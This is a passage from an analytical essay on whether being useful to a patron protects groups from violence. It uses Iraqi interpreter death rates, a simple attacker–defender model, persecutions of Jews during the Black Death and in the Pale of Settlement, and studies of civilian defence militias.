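Those figures imply that about 45 in every 1,000 interpreters died. To compare this with the danger to soldiers, we also need to know how long people served. Goldberg's *Death and Injury Rates of U.S. Military Personnel in Iraq* (2010) divides deaths by person-years (one person present for one year). Up to 10 January 2007, the American military lost 416 people per 100,000 person-years, or 4.2 per 1,000. His figures up to July 2008 give a rate of about 4.0 per 1,000.

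The companies' figures do not include length of service, so the table below uses three assumptions about it. The table also uses the count from PEN America's article, which covers almost the same period as Goldberg's 4.2. By then Titan had counted 257 dead interpreters, and more than 5,000 local people had served.

| Average length of service | Deaths per 1,000 a year, to early 2007 (257 of 5,000) | Deaths per 1,000 a year, to March 2008 (360 of 8,000) |
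|---|---|---|
| One year | 51 | 45 |
| Two years | 26 | 23 |
| The whole period | 13 | 9 |
| *American military personnel* | *4.2* | *4.0* |

The interpreters' death rate in the third row is almost certainly too low, because it assumes that every interpreter started on the first day of the war and never left. Even so, it is two to three times that of the American military. If the average interpreter served for two years, the rate was about six times as high.

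Another comparison requires no assumption about length of service. About 3.3 interpreters survived an injury for every one who died, compared with 7.6 American service members who survived a wound for every one who died. The gap would probably be wider if the interpreters' figure included only wounds, because ProPublica's partial casualty list also includes a dog bite and several hernias. One explanation is that gunmen often attacked interpreters at close range, when the interpreters had no body armour and no medic nearby. Where the list gives a cause of death, gunshots far outnumber bombs, and there are also kidnappings, a beheading and a death under torture.

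These numbers are rough. Both hiring totals are minimums, and a higher total would lower the death rate. Some of the dead were not Iraqis, and a few died of heart attacks or drowning. Companies may also have missed people who died after leaving the job, which would make the true toll higher. Goldberg's figure of 4.2 per 1,000 covers the whole theatre of operations, including troops in Kuwait and Qatar and ships in the Gulf. The soldiers who patrolled with interpreters must have run a greater risk, so the gap between them and their interpreters was smaller than it appears in the table.

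Measuring how much working for the Americans changed an Iraqi's risk of death would require the death rate of similar Iraqis who did not work for them, rather than that of soldiers.

### What the killers wanted

The killings did little to deny the Americans interpreters. They removed about one in twenty over nearly four years, and Titan was able to keep hiring.

There is more evidence of deterrence. When Adil was interpreting for the British in Basra, insurgents pushed at least three letters under his family's door telling them to quit, and notes on nearby lampposts listed neighbours already killed for collaborating. Adil left Basra, but he went to Baghdad and took a job with Titan, which paid about three times a policeman's salary. His brother, who had also worked for the British, followed after gunmen fired on him and shot a fellow interpreter in the face. The threats drove both brothers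 from working for one coalition army to working for another. The threats may have worked better on people who never applied for such jobs, but casualty lists do not include those people.

Punishment probably explains why interpreters remained in danger after they stopped working. The wounded men in Jordan saw returning to Iraq as a death sentence, although many could never have worked for the Americans again. One of them, from Karbala, said that militias ran the hospitals and that he would be dead within a day if he told a doctor how he had been wounded. Someone in his position had little to gain by quitting, so punishing former interpreters undercut the message of the letters.

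### Was it the work or the neighbourhood?

According to Titan, most of the 257 dead interpreters were killed while on home leave. This suggests the objection that they died because they lived among their enemies, and that their usefulness had little to do with it. American soldiers were useful to the same army, but they took leave in places where no militia was waiting for them.

The objection is right about how the killers got their opportunity. On the table's most cautious assumption, killings on home leave alone came to nearly 7 per 1,000 a year, more than the American military's death rate from all causes. But living in Basra or Baghdad does not explain why gunmen targeted interpreters rather than their neighbors. The letters to Adil's family demanded that they stop working for the coalition, and the lamppost notes gave collaboration as the reason for the killings. The interpreter who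 swallowed his badge in the trunk of a car expected his captors to kill him only if they learned who he worked for.

The evidence cannot show whether danger rose with usefulness. If militias killed anyone who took American money, a cleaner on a base might have been in as much danger as an interpreter whom a whole company relied on. Settling this would require comparing death rates for cleaners, drivers and interpreters from the same neighbourhoods. Either way, the interpreters' usefulness contributed to their deaths, because it was why the Americans had hired them.

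The objection also points to something the Americans could have changed, since housing all interpreters and their families inside guarded compounds would have made them much harder to reach. After one interpreter was murdered, it was too dangerous for his widow and children to stay at home, so L-3 housed them in its Green Zone compound for months while they waited for his death benefit.

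## A worked model of protection against attack

A patron has to decide how much to spend on guarded compounds for its workers, and its rival has to decide whether attacking them is still worthwhile. The hypothetical model below combines these decisions, with numbers chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

A patron loses u if its rival destroys a group of workers. The patron first spends d on guarding them, and the rival sees d before deciding whether to attack. An attack costs the rival c and succeeds with probability 1/(1 + d), so it always succeeds against an unguarded group, half the time if d is 1, and a quarter of the time if d is 3. Success is worth r × u to the rival. In the basic version, c is 2 and r is 1, so the rival gains exactly what the patron loses.

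The closest published model to this one is about terrorism. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) uses the same formula for success in its worked examples, in which a state protects two sites and a terrorist then chooses between them.

### Deterring attacks or living with them

The rival attacks if its expected gain is greater than its cost:

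u/(1 + d) > 2

If u is 2 or less, attacking does not pay even when the group has no guards, so nobody attacks and nobody guards.

If u is above 2, the patron has two options. It can deter the rival by spending enough to bring the expected gain down to 2. That requires 1 + d = u/2, so the patron spends u/2 − 1. (A rival that would only break even is assumed to stay at home.)

The other option is to accept that the rival will attack and to limit the damage. The patron's total cost is then what it spends plus what it expects to lose:

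d + u/(1 + d)

A little more guarding costs 1 per unit and reduces the expected loss by u/(1 + d)² per unit. The patron should stop spending when the two are equal, at 1 + d = √u. It then spends √u − 1, attacks succeed with probability 1/√u, and the expected loss is √u, so spending and expected loss total 2√u − 1.

Deterrence is cheaper as long as u/2 − 1 is less than 2√u − 1, which is true when u is below 16.

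| Usefulness, u | Cost of deterring attacks | Cost of living with attacks | What the patron spends | Chance that the rival destroys the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 16 | 7 | 7 | 7 or 3 | 0 or 1 in 4 |
| 25 | 11.5 | 9 | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 49 | 19 | 9 | 1 in 10 |

The risk is zero up to a usefulness, u, of 16, then jumps to one in four and falls slowly as u rises further. The jump happens because the cost of deterring attacks rises in proportion to u, while the cost of living with them rises only with the square root of u. At 16, the patron stops deterring attacks and cuts its guarding from 7 to 3.

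Both effects of usefulness appear in the row for 25. Without guards, the rival would certainly destroy a group this useful but would ignore a useless one, so the exposure effect raises the risk from zero to one. Guarding then lowers the risk to one in five, which is still higher than if the group had never been useful. In this version of the model, a useful group can never be safer than a useless one, because the only danger comes from a rival that wants to hurt the patron.

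### A rival with a grudge

Now suppose that the rival also gains 2.5 from destroying the group, however useful the group is. At u = 9, a successful attack gains the rival 11.5. The patron must spend 4.75 to deter it, slightly less than the 5 it would cost to live with attacks, so the group stays safe. At u = 0, the patron has nothing to lose and spends nothing, so the rival attacks, spending 2 for a certain gain of 2.5. Deterrence is now cheaper than living with attacks only if the group is worth between 0.5 and about 10.4.

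Whether usefulness has helped this group depends on why its rival hates it. If the rival hates the group for serving the patron, the group would have been safe had it never served, and it is now safe only until the patron stops needing it. Patrons have withdrawn protection from such groups in several real wars. But if the rival already hated the group, for its religion for example, the rival would have destroyed it if it had no patron, so its usefulness keeps it alive.

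If the rival's grudge is worth more than 4, deterrence is never worthwhile and the rival always attacks. Destruction is then certain for a group worth 1 or less, but its probability is one in three for a group worth 9 and one in ten for a group worth 100. When the rival will attack in any case, being more useful can only make a group safer.

### Dearer guards, cheaper attacks and capture

The table below returns to the basic model, without the grudge, and changes one assumption in each row.

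| Change | Patron deters attacks up to | Chance that an attack on a group worth 9 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | u = 16 | No attack |
| Guarding costs twice as much | u = 8 | 47 percent |
| Attacking costs 1 instead of 2 | u = 4 | 33 percent |
| The rival can seize the group and use its work | u = 6.25 | 33 percent |

Guarding workers is expensive when they live scattered across a city, as the interpreters in Baghdad did. If each unit of protection costs 2, deterring attacks on a group worth 9 costs 7. Buying only 1.12 units and accepting some risk of attack is cheaper, with a total cost of about 6.5 including expected losses.

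The cost of attacking, c, matters even more. The patron deters attacks up to u = 4(c/r)², so halving c cuts the limit to a quarter. A militia whose gunmen already live in the neighbourhood has a low c.

As c rises, the patron's spending can rise before it falls. For a group worth 25, the patron spends 4 when c is 2. When c is 3, it can afford to deter the rival and spends 7.3. When c is 6, deterrence takes only 3.2. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier 2005), a plain-language draft about defending targets from terrorists, describes the same rise and fall. When attacks cost little, raising their cost slightly gives guards a better chance of deterring anyone. When attacks already cost a lot, they are so unlikely that guards add little. In one of Mathews and Lowenberg's examples, raising the cost of an attack from 0.2 to about 0.36 also leads the state to spend more. It more than doubles its security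 spending and deters the terrorist completely.

A rival gains more from a successful attack if it can capture the group and use its work. Suppose that work is worth 60 percent as much to the rival as it was to the patron, the same proportion as in the earlier example of the interpreter who changes sides. Success is then worth 1.6u to the rival, so attacks are harder to deter, and a group worth 9 that was safe now faces an attack that succeeds one time in three. But success means capture, and the captors have a reason to keep the workers alive and guard them. The original patron then has a reason to attack the workers. It may have a reason to do so even before they are captured, because a patron that counts its rival's gain as its own loss would rather see its workers dead than captured.

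### Several groups and one attack

Suppose the patron has two groups, worth 16 and 9, and the rival can attack only one of them. If neither has guards, the rival attacks the group worth 16. If the patron spends 3 on guarding that group, the rival's expected gain there falls to 4, so the rival attacks and destroys the group worth 9 instead. The group worth 9 would have been safer if the patron had guarded neither.

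Terrorists do seem to move between targets like this. Mathews and Lowenberg cite Enders and Sandler, who found that terrorists switched from hijackings to kidnappings after airports installed metal detectors. They also cite Brandt and Sandler, who found that terrorists attacked businesses and private individuals more often as governments and armies defended themselves better. A patron's civilian workers are an obvious next target when its soldiers become hard to reach.

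Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, works out in several settings how a defender should divide limited protection among targets when the attacker will see the result. For many targets, according to Mathews and Lowenberg, he uses a minimax method, which makes the attacker's best option as poor as possible. Suppose a patron has 4 units of protection to divide between two groups, one worth 20 and the other 10. The first unit goes to the more valuable group, which lowers the attacker's expected gain there to 10, the same as for the other group. The patron then splits the remaining 3 units two to one, so the more valuable group ends up with 3 and the other with 1, and the attacker can expect only 5 from attacking either. A third group worth 4 would get no protection and need none, because the attacker could do better elsewhere.

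Powell also considers spending that protects every site at once, such as border defence and intelligence. For an army with local workers, that might mean keeping armed groups out of a district instead of posting guards at each worker's house. The advantage of this shared protection grows with the number of groups. If a patron has two groups worth 9 each, it would have to spend 3.5 on each to deter the rival, 7 in all. Spending 1.12 on each and accepting an attack on one of them costs about 6.5 in spending and expected losses, so the patron does that, and the attack succeeds 47 percent of the time. Either group would have been safe as the patron's only one. With nine such groups, the patron guards none of them, because it would have to pay for any protection nine times to stop a single attack. The rival destroys one group, and each group has a one in nine chance of being the target. Raising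 the cost of an attack from 2 to 9 would protect all nine without any guards.

Bier reports a similar result for large numbers of equally valuable targets, where a single defender does best by protecting none of them. If each target has its own defender, the defenders spend more, because each gains by diverting the attacker to another target. Bier calls this a security race and considers it wasteful, though the workers may disagree. If the two groups worth 9 had separate patrons, each patron would keep raising its spending to stay ahead of the other until both had spent 3.5 and the rival gave up attacking. The patrons would pay 7 between them instead of 6.5, and both groups would be safe.

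### Groups that attract attacks away from others

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson 2007), the academic paper behind Bier's draft, models a defender who does not know how much the attacker values each target, only how likely each possible value is. Guarding one target therefore makes an attack on another more likely but not certain. In the model, the defender sometimes does best to leave a target unprotected, and sometimes prefers a target to be more vulnerable even if making it safer would cost nothing.

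The patron can have that preference even if it knows exactly what its rival wants. Suppose the patron would lose 16 if its engineers were destroyed and 4 if its porters were, while the rival would gain 10 from destroying either group. The patron has spent 1 on guarding the engineers and 4 on guarding the porters. The rival expects to gain 5 from attacking the engineers and 2 from attacking the porters, so it attacks the engineers, and the patron expects to lose 8. If the patron cuts the porters' protection to 0.6, the rival expects to gain 6.25 from attacking them, so it attacks them instead. The patron now expects to lose only 2.5, even if removing the guards saves it nothing. The porters' chance of being destroyed has risen from zero to more than 60 percent.

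*Choosing What to Protect* is about cities, buildings and types of attack, where it makes sense to steer an attack towards the less valuable target. When the targets are groups of people, the same policy sacrifices one group for another. *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* (2024), another model in which the attacker's values are unknown, also finds that when the defender protects two sites, the attacker is more likely to choose the one where the defender expects to lose less. A group that is useful to a patron, but less useful than its neighbours, can therefore be in more danger than both the patron's best workers and people who do not work for the patron.

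### What the model leaves out

The patron in the model never wants to harm the group. The worst it can do is spend nothing, so no value of u can represent the Nazi leaders who destroyed the Łódź ghetto. To represent them, the patron's payoff would have to include hatred, as with the model of mass killing.

Nobody in the model makes mistakes, either. A patron that spends only enough to deter the rival leaves no margin for error. At u = 9 it spends 3.5, just enough to make an attack unprofitable. If the rival mistakenly believes the group is worth 10, it attacks and has a 22 percent chance of success. The rival may also attack people who have never worked for the patron, and they have no guards.

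In the model, the rival already knows how useful every group is, so it learns nothing from seeing the guards. Real rivals often have to guess, and they can infer from the guards which groups are useful. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), Powell examines a defender that knows which site is weakest but may reveal the weakness to the attacker by adding protection there. Bier makes a similar point about attackers who look for whatever the defender values most. An Iraqi interpreter who hid his badge in his shoe would have gained little from two American soldiers at his front door, since they could have revealed his job. Secrecy could protect people like him better than guards, although it cannot deter anyone.

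The model also fixes the size of the rival's attack. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, a 2007 paper by Zhuang and Bier, lets the attacker choose how much effort to make, and finds that more protection can lead it either to reduce its effort or to increase it to compensate.

Finally, the model includes guarding only as a benefit to the workers. The patron loses u whether they run away or die, so it has the same reason to prevent either, and a fence can prevent both. Bandar Hasan could have quit his job and left the base, but the Jews of Łódź could not leave the ghetto, and that confinement kept them both available for work and within reach of their killers.

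## Middleman minorities: useful to a society and attacked in its crises

In the worked model, the attackers want to hurt a patron, but minorities who live by lending and trading have more often had to fear their own customers than their patron's enemies.

A *middleman minority* is an ethnic or religious group concentrated in work that connects other people, such as lending, trade or tax collection. Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, give as examples the Chinese in Indonesia, the Lebanese in Sierra Leone, the Armenians in the Ottoman Empire and the Jews of medieval western Europe. A ruler often taxes such a group and borrows from it, and so has reason to act as its patron. The majority also benefits by buying and borrowing from the group, but people who owe money to a lender or compete with one may want the lender gone.

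Scholars disagree about whether working as middlemen makes a minority safer. Edna Bonacich and others argue that it provokes attacks, because the majority sees lending and trade as parasitic. Many economists argue that a group is safer doing work the majority does not do, because it competes with fewer people and more people would miss its services. Two studies of violence against Jews, one of medieval towns and one of the Russian Empire, appear to support opposite sides.

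### Plague and persecution, 1347–1352

The Black Death arrived through the Sicilian port of Messina in October 1347 and killed about 40 percent of Europe's population within five years. Many Christians blamed the Jews. In September 1348, interrogators at Chillon Castle in Switzerland tortured Jews into confessing that they had poisoned wells, and the story spread along the Rhine.

*Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) covers 124 towns that had a Jewish community in 1347 and have an estimated plague death toll. During the plague years, 58 of these towns (47 percent) persecuted their Jews. Pogroms took place in 53 towns and expulsions in 13, so some had both.

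In theory, a deadlier plague could make persecution more or less likely. It gave people more deaths to blame on the Jews, but it also wrecked trade and credit, which made Jewish lenders and merchants harder to do without. In the data, each additional percentage point of plague mortality was associated with a 0.9-point fall in the chance of persecution. That implies a chance of about 74 percent in a town that lost a tenth of its people, 47 percent in one that lost four tenths and 20 percent in one that lost seven tenths. These estimates assume a straight-line relationship, which simplifies the pattern a little. The risk rose with mortality at first, peaked at about 80 percent in towns where 16 percent of people had died, and then fell.

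### Did the deaths cause the difference?

The hardest-hit towns do not seem to have been more tolerant before the plague. Jedwab and colleagues checked four earlier periods, the shortest being 1341–1346 and the longest 1200–1346, and found that these towns had not persecuted Jews less often than others. Mortality was also unrelated to a town's size or its general access to trade. Venice lost 60 percent of its people, for example, and Milan 15 percent.

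They also used two *instruments*. An instrument is something that changes the supposed cause, here mortality, but has no other way of affecting the outcome. The first is a town's closeness to Messina, holding constant its access to all other towns. The plague was deadliest in its first months, so towns with good transport links to Messina tended to suffer more. Messina was only the 45th largest city in the sample, so there is little other reason for links to it to matter. The second is the month the plague arrived. Each month of delay lowered mortality by about 0.87 percentage points.

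| Method | Fall in the chance of persecution per extra point of mortality |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 0.9 points |
| Holding 27 town characteristics constant | 0.5 |
| Allowing for late arrival and distance from Chillon | 0.7 |
| Instrument: closeness to Messina | 1.6 |
| Instrument: month of arrival | 2.8 |

The last figure is the least reliable. Towns that the plague reached after September 1348 had fewer deaths, but they had also had time to hear the story about the wells, and that story alone could have led to persecution. The third row addresses this problem more directly and still shows a clear effect. The true effect is probably closer to the first three rows than to the last.

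Another possibility is that the survivors in the worst-hit towns were too few or too sick to attack anyone. But a mob needed little organisation, and the average town still had about 11,000 people after the plague. The result also holds without the towns that lost half their people or more.

Heavier mortality did not protect Jews near Chillon, along the Rhine, or near places where Christians had accused Jews of ritual murder in the thirteenth century. A town's need for its Jews seems to have mattered only where people did not firmly believe that the Jews were killing them.

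### Lending made Jews both targets and assets

In the 51 of the 124 towns where Jews lent money, each extra percentage point of mortality lowered the chance of persecution by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 in the other towns. Jedwab and colleagues take this as evidence that towns protected Jews whose services they needed.

By the paper's own estimates, though, persecution was 60 percentage points more likely at zero mortality in towns where Jews lent money, and this gap shrinks by 0.8 points for each percentage point of mortality. In a town that lost 40 percent of its people, which is about the average, Jews were therefore some 28 points more likely to be persecuted if they lent money. The gap closes only at a mortality of about 75 percent, and 101 of the 124 towns lost less than half their people. The paper's conclusion fits the largest towns and those at the crossing of trade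 routes better, because there the gap closes at a mortality of about a third.

So lending appears to have raised the danger in most towns and to have given people a reason to hold back only in a catastrophe. Debtors had a motive to kill lenders, since they could then avoid repaying them. But part of the gap between towns with and without lending may come from the records. Information on both lending and persecution comes largely from encyclopedia entries, and a town with a longer entry is more likely to have both on record.

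### Patrons who wanted to protect Jews and could not

A town's leaders often had more to lose from a massacre of Jews than the people who carried it out. The leaders borrowed from Jews and taxed them, and other groups would have to make up the lost taxes. The patrician leaders of Strasbourg, Basel and Freiburg agreed to protect the Jews from popular demands if they could.

During the plague years, Strasbourg's council argued that nobody should kill the Jews on hearsay. This made enemies of the artisans, the nobles and the guild members who saw Jews as competitors. The council fell, and one of the new government's first acts was to destroy the Jewish community. Regensburg's Jews, who lent on a large scale to princes, churchmen and merchants, survived those years, and the city prospered by taking in rich refugees.

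Strasbourg's failure was more typical. By Jedwab and colleagues' count, local authorities tried to prevent a persecution in 11 towns and succeeded in three. The authorities who failed had good reason to protect these people but too little force to do it. Some elites organised the massacres themselves, perhaps to keep popular anger from turning into wider disorder.

Many towns seem to have regretted losing their Jews. Some offered Jews tax breaks to resettle, and Jews were back in Nuremberg soon after the killings there. Towns that had persecuted their Jews grew about 21 percent more slowly in later centuries, though other things may have caused both the violence and the slow growth.

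### Pogroms in the Pale of Settlement

The Pale of Settlement was the western part of the Russian Empire where Jews were allowed to live. In 1897, 4.8 million Jews lived there, about 11 percent of its population. The law barred them from farming in most of the Pale, and they made up 92 percent of grain traders and 37 percent of moneylenders.

Grosfeld and colleagues divided the Pale into 576 squares of half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, and recorded whether each square had a pogrom in each year from 1800 to 1927. They found 638 pogroms. The chance of a pogrom in a given square and year was about half a percent, but most pogroms came in three waves, in 1881–1882, 1903–1906 and 1917–1921.

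The economists then looked for two kinds of crisis, bad harvests and political turmoil. They identified local crop failures mainly from very hot springs, which cut the grain harvest by about a fifth, and treated crop failures in the main grain-growing regions as a sign of high prices throughout the Pale. They defined political turmoil as a lost war, an invasion, a violent succession, a general strike or a revolution, plus the year after it.

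Neither a local crop failure nor high grain prices raised the risk of a pogrom in politically stable years. Even the famine of 1891, the empire's largest, did not set off a wave of pogroms. During political turmoil, a local crop failure raised the risk in a grid square by 2.9 percentage points, and high grain prices raised it by 3.8. The crop failures that coincided with turmoil were no worse than those in stable years.

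Where the pogroms happened depended on what the local Jews did for a living. When a crop failure, high prices and turmoil all struck a place at once, the estimated chance of a pogrom was about zero if the place had no Jewish lenders and Jews made up as small a share of its grain traders as anywhere in the Pale. The chance was 12.5 percent if all the lenders and grain traders were Jewish. Jewish craftsmen, carters and traders in other goods brought no such increase.

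Far more people were in danger than those who did this work. An average square had about 7,600 Jews, of whom 15 were lenders and 323 were grain traders, though innkeepers and others lent on the side. Mobs attacked Jews of every age and many occupations. When people identify a service with a whole group, all its members can become targets because of what a few do.

Jews were not assigned to lending at random, so they may have become lenders where people already hated them. To test this, Grosfeld and colleagues mapped violence against Jews before 1800 and the places that had published antisemitic books in the eighteenth century. Both predicted pogroms during turmoil, but the link between pogroms and Jews' work in lending and grain trading remained after controlling for both. It also held when the researchers compared neighbouring squares on the map. The evidence on when pogroms happened is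 weaker than the evidence on where, because it rests largely on three waves.

### Why turmoil turned debtors against lenders

Peasants borrowed at planting time and repaid after the harvest. When the harvest failed, lenders commonly postponed or cancelled the debt, although they could have had the police seize the debtor's valuables. Grain traders likewise let buyers pay later when prices were high. In effect, lenders and traders insured their customers against bad years because they expected to keep doing business with them.

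An invented example shows how much depends on that expectation. A peasant owes a lender 8 after a failed harvest. The lender can seize goods worth 6 and end the relationship, or cancel the debt and go on earning 1 a year from the peasant's custom. If the relationship has a chance s of surviving each year, the number of further years they can expect is

s/(1 − s)

When s is 95 percent, they can expect 19 more years, so cancelling the debt is worth 19 to the lender and seizing the goods is worth only 6. When s falls to 80 percent, they can expect four more years, and the lender gains more by seizing the goods.

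The peasant faces a similar choice. If access to credit is worth 1 a year to the peasant, and the risk of punishment is ignored, driving the lender away would cancel a debt of 8 but end all future credit. The peasant would lose by this with 19 years of credit ahead, but gain with only four. The same loss of confidence in the future that makes the lender demand payment also gives the peasant less reason to keep the lender alive.

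Turmoil in the Russian Empire left debtors unable to promise credibly that they would repay the next year. After revolutionaries assassinated Tsar Alexander II in 1881, peasants feared that the new tsar would bring back serfdom. Debtors also risked being conscripted or displaced by war and having their property nationalised in a revolution.

Grosfeld and colleagues have no records of lenders calling in loans, so they infer this explanation from where and when the pogroms happened. These crises also had weaker effects where farmers grew more wheat for sale, which supports the explanation because such farmers probably had more reserves and needed less credit after a bad harvest.

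They also argue against two rival explanations. Pogroms depended on Jewish occupations and did not follow famines in politically quiet years, so peasants were not simply making Jews scapegoats for hard times. The pattern also appeared in the first two waves, before the state collapsed in 1917, so turmoil did not matter only because it weakened the police. In 1881 the authorities arrested 3,675 people for taking part, but police stood by during some of the worst pogroms of the second wave. After 1917, the overall Jewish share of the population became a much stronger predictor of violence, so the absence of law did add a danger that had little to do with lending.

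### When the expectation of a shared future protects

Both studies fit the idea that a useful minority is safer while it and its neighbours expect to keep needing each other. The plague killed huge numbers of people, but it lasted about five months in a typical town, and the survivors could expect the same laws and much the same economy afterwards. They would need credit soon, and in many places there were few other lenders. In the Pale, the rules were in doubt, so a lender's future services were worth much less.

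One difficulty with this explanation is that debtors also cannot promise to repay in a town where half the people are dying. Jedwab and colleagues consider that such death rates might have made people stop caring about the long term, which would have led to more persecution in the worst-hit towns, but there was less. Perhaps people could imagine their town after the plague more easily than Russian peasants could imagine life after a revolution. Neither study measured what people expected, so this explanation is only a plausible reading of the two results together.

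The two settings also differed in how much income rulers stood to lose. Medieval Jews often lent to rulers and paid them special taxes. The Jews of the Pale were mostly poor and had no such tie to the crown, which taxed them double and restricted where they could live and work. The Russian state punished rioters because it feared disorder, and would have lost little income if the lenders had gone.

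A population's value to a patron also depends on how long the patron expects to need it. If an army gains 10 units of value a year from its interpreters and expects to stay for ten years, it could lose up to 100 by losing them all. In its last year it would lose only 10, even though each interpreter works as hard as before. Guards that were worth paying for at the start may then seem a waste of money.

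### Replaceable lenders

Protection should also weaken when the majority can get the same service elsewhere. The Protestant Reformation, which began in 1517, provides a test. Jews had an advantage in lending because the Catholic Church banned Christians from lending at interest and because Jews were more literate than their neighbours. In Protestant regions the ban lapsed and Christians began lending too.

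Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, compare more than 1,000 German cities over 600 years. After the Reformation, persecutions and anti-Jewish publications became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones, especially in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders. Competition explains why the change was larger in those cities, because Christian lenders could gain from driving Jews out and borrowers depended less on Jewish lenders. Protestant preaching might have increased hostility everywhere, but it would not by itself explain the difference between cities.

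Jedwab and colleagues offer a similar but much less convincing test. They find that heavier plague mortality did not lower the risk of persecution in the towns closest to Christian financial centres such as Florence, Genoa and Venice, and suggest that Jews there were easier to replace. But the estimated risk in those towns starts 84 points lower than elsewhere, so it is about zero whatever the mortality. Jews near these centres were replaceable and seem to have been safe, so something other than economic need must have protected them.

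Grosfeld and colleagues cite Saumitra Jha's 2013 study of South Asian ports, which found that Muslim traders avoided violence because of their economic value to the Hindu majority. Elsewhere in India, tolerance depended on whether Muslims' services complemented those of their Hindu neighbours or competed with them. This agrees with the German evidence and shows that the pattern is not limited to Christians and Jews.

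### Neighbours need lenders, and rival armies do not

The attackers in these studies were mostly neighbours, which limits how far the findings apply to a war between a patron and its rival. Doing work that neighbours need but do not do themselves can protect a minority, because the people most able to attack it also depend on it. A peasant who kills the only lender in the district will have nowhere to borrow next spring. A rival army does not borrow from its enemy's lenders, so it does not have this reason to hold back, and it could attack them because their lending helps the enemy.

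The studies also record whether a place had a persecution, but they lack reliable death counts for most persecutions, so we cannot use them to estimate how much more likely a lender was to die than a Jewish tailor on the same street or a Christian peasant.

Two earlier uprisings in the lands that became the Pale more closely resemble a rival's attack on a client population. In 1648 and again in 1768, Orthodox rebels rose against the Polish Catholic nobility. Many Jews managed the nobles' estates as leaseholders, and the rebels killed them along with the Poles. Grosfeld and colleagues leave these killings out of their count of pogroms because the nobles were the main target. The leaseholders were in danger because they worked for a patron whose enemies could reach them.

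## Village militias: less violence from the government, more from the rebels

Many modern governments have asked rural people to guard their own villages and identify the insurgents who live there. A militia that does this is called a *civilian defence force*. This work gives rebels an even more direct reason to attack than managing a noble's estate did.

Clayton and Thomson define these forces as groups made up mostly of civilians who live at home, stay in the area where they joined, and mainly keep insurgents out by patrolling, reporting suspects and doing some fighting. Peru's and Guatemala's civil patrols and Turkey's Village Guards all fit the definition, as do 50 of the 331 pro-government militias in a worldwide database covering 1981 to 2007. Members are useful because they know who belongs in the village, but living at home also makes them easy to find at night.

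### What Clayton and Thomson predicted and counted

The study tests three hypotheses about what happens when a government has a civilian defence force:

1. The government kills fewer civilians indiscriminately, because the militia can tell it who the insurgents are.
2. The rebels kill more civilians indiscriminately, because they are losing control of people who now help the government.
3. The war as a whole becomes deadlier, because more people take part, the government finds more insurgents, and the rebels start fighting defectors from their own side.

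The predictions about civilians draw on Kalyvas's argument that armed groups kill indiscriminately where they lack information and control.

Clayton and Thomson recorded whether each country at war had such a militia in each year from 1981 to 2005. They compared this with counts of civilians whom governments and rebels deliberately killed from 1989 to 2005. The government data cover 529 country-years. The rebel data have 820 entries, one per group per year, covering 203 groups in 70 countries.

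These counts match the hypotheses only loosely. They include selective killings as well as indiscriminate ones, and leave out accidental civilian deaths, such as when a bomb aimed at insurgents hits the wrong house. If militias also prevent such accidents, the counts understate how much militias help.

The study uses negative binomial regression, a method for counts that are usually small but occasionally very large. Each factor in the model multiplies the expected number of deaths. The study controls for a country's income, population, terrain, political system and excluded ethnic groups. The models of civilian killings also control for whether the same side had killed civilians the year before. The full version adds controls for features of the war, such as its length, the rebels' strength relative to the government and the presence of peacekeepers.

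| Deaths in a year | Without a civilian defence force | With one | Change | 95 percent range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed by the government | 66 | 22 | −67% | −86% to −27% |
| Civilians killed by each rebel group | 63 | 153 | +143% | +36% to +358% |
| Battle deaths | 220 | 751 | +241% | +121% to +430% |

The ranges, calculated from the study's standard errors, all exclude zero but are wide. The rebel estimate is also less certain in the simpler version of the model, which leaves out these features of the war. In that version, rebel killings roughly double, with a range from a 2 percent increase to one of more than 260 percent.

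Militias with no official link to the state showed the opposite pattern. Where they operated, governments killed nearly 80 percent more civilians and rebels killed about 60 percent fewer. This supports the idea that civilian defence forces affect violence because their members are local people who know the insurgents and live within their reach.

### Whether civilians are better off overall

In a typical case, rebel killings of civilians rise by more than government killings fall where there is a militia. With one rebel group, killings by both sides add up to 129 civilian deaths a year without a militia and 175 with one, an increase of about a third. With two rebel groups, each as deadly as the one in the table, the total rises from 192 to 328.

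If the percentages hold everywhere, a militia lowers the total number of civilians killed only where the government had been killing more than about twice as many as the rebels. Suppose an army kills 300 civilians a year and the rebels kill 50. With a militia, the army would kill 100 and the rebels about 121, so the total would fall from 350 to 221. Villagers who fear the army most may therefore have good reason to join its militia, even if they expect the rebels to punish them.

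Clayton and Thomson do not test the combined total, and the uncertainty is large enough to reverse its direction. The 129 deaths would fall to about 95 at the favourable ends of both ranges and rise to nearly 340 at the unfavourable ends. The evidence that each effect exists is much stronger than the evidence that the exposure effect is the larger of the two.

These sums also leave out battle deaths, which rise by far more than deliberate killings of civilians. Some of the extra dead are presumably militia members, who are ordinary villagers most of the time. An estimate of whether the village became safer should include their deaths, but the battle figures combine them with those of soldiers and rebels.

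### Which came first, the militia or the violence?

The selection problem applies here too, since governments may raise militias where rebels are already violent. The simplest version of this objection, that militias merely appear in violent wars, doesn't fit the results, because government killings should then be higher in those wars too, and they were lower.

A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Rebels who murder villagers give them a reason to side with the government, which then has less reason to kill them. Such wars would have more rebel violence, less government violence and many militias even if the militias had no effect on the violence.

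Controlling for earlier killings and matching similar conflict years both help with this problem. The results also held when Clayton and Thomson controlled for the number of people killed over the previous one to five years, and when they dropped the deadliest years. But they could not rely on comparing the same country before and after it raised a militia, because 85 percent of the conflicts in the rebel data either always had one or never did. The study mostly compares different wars, so unrecorded differences between them could explain part of the result.

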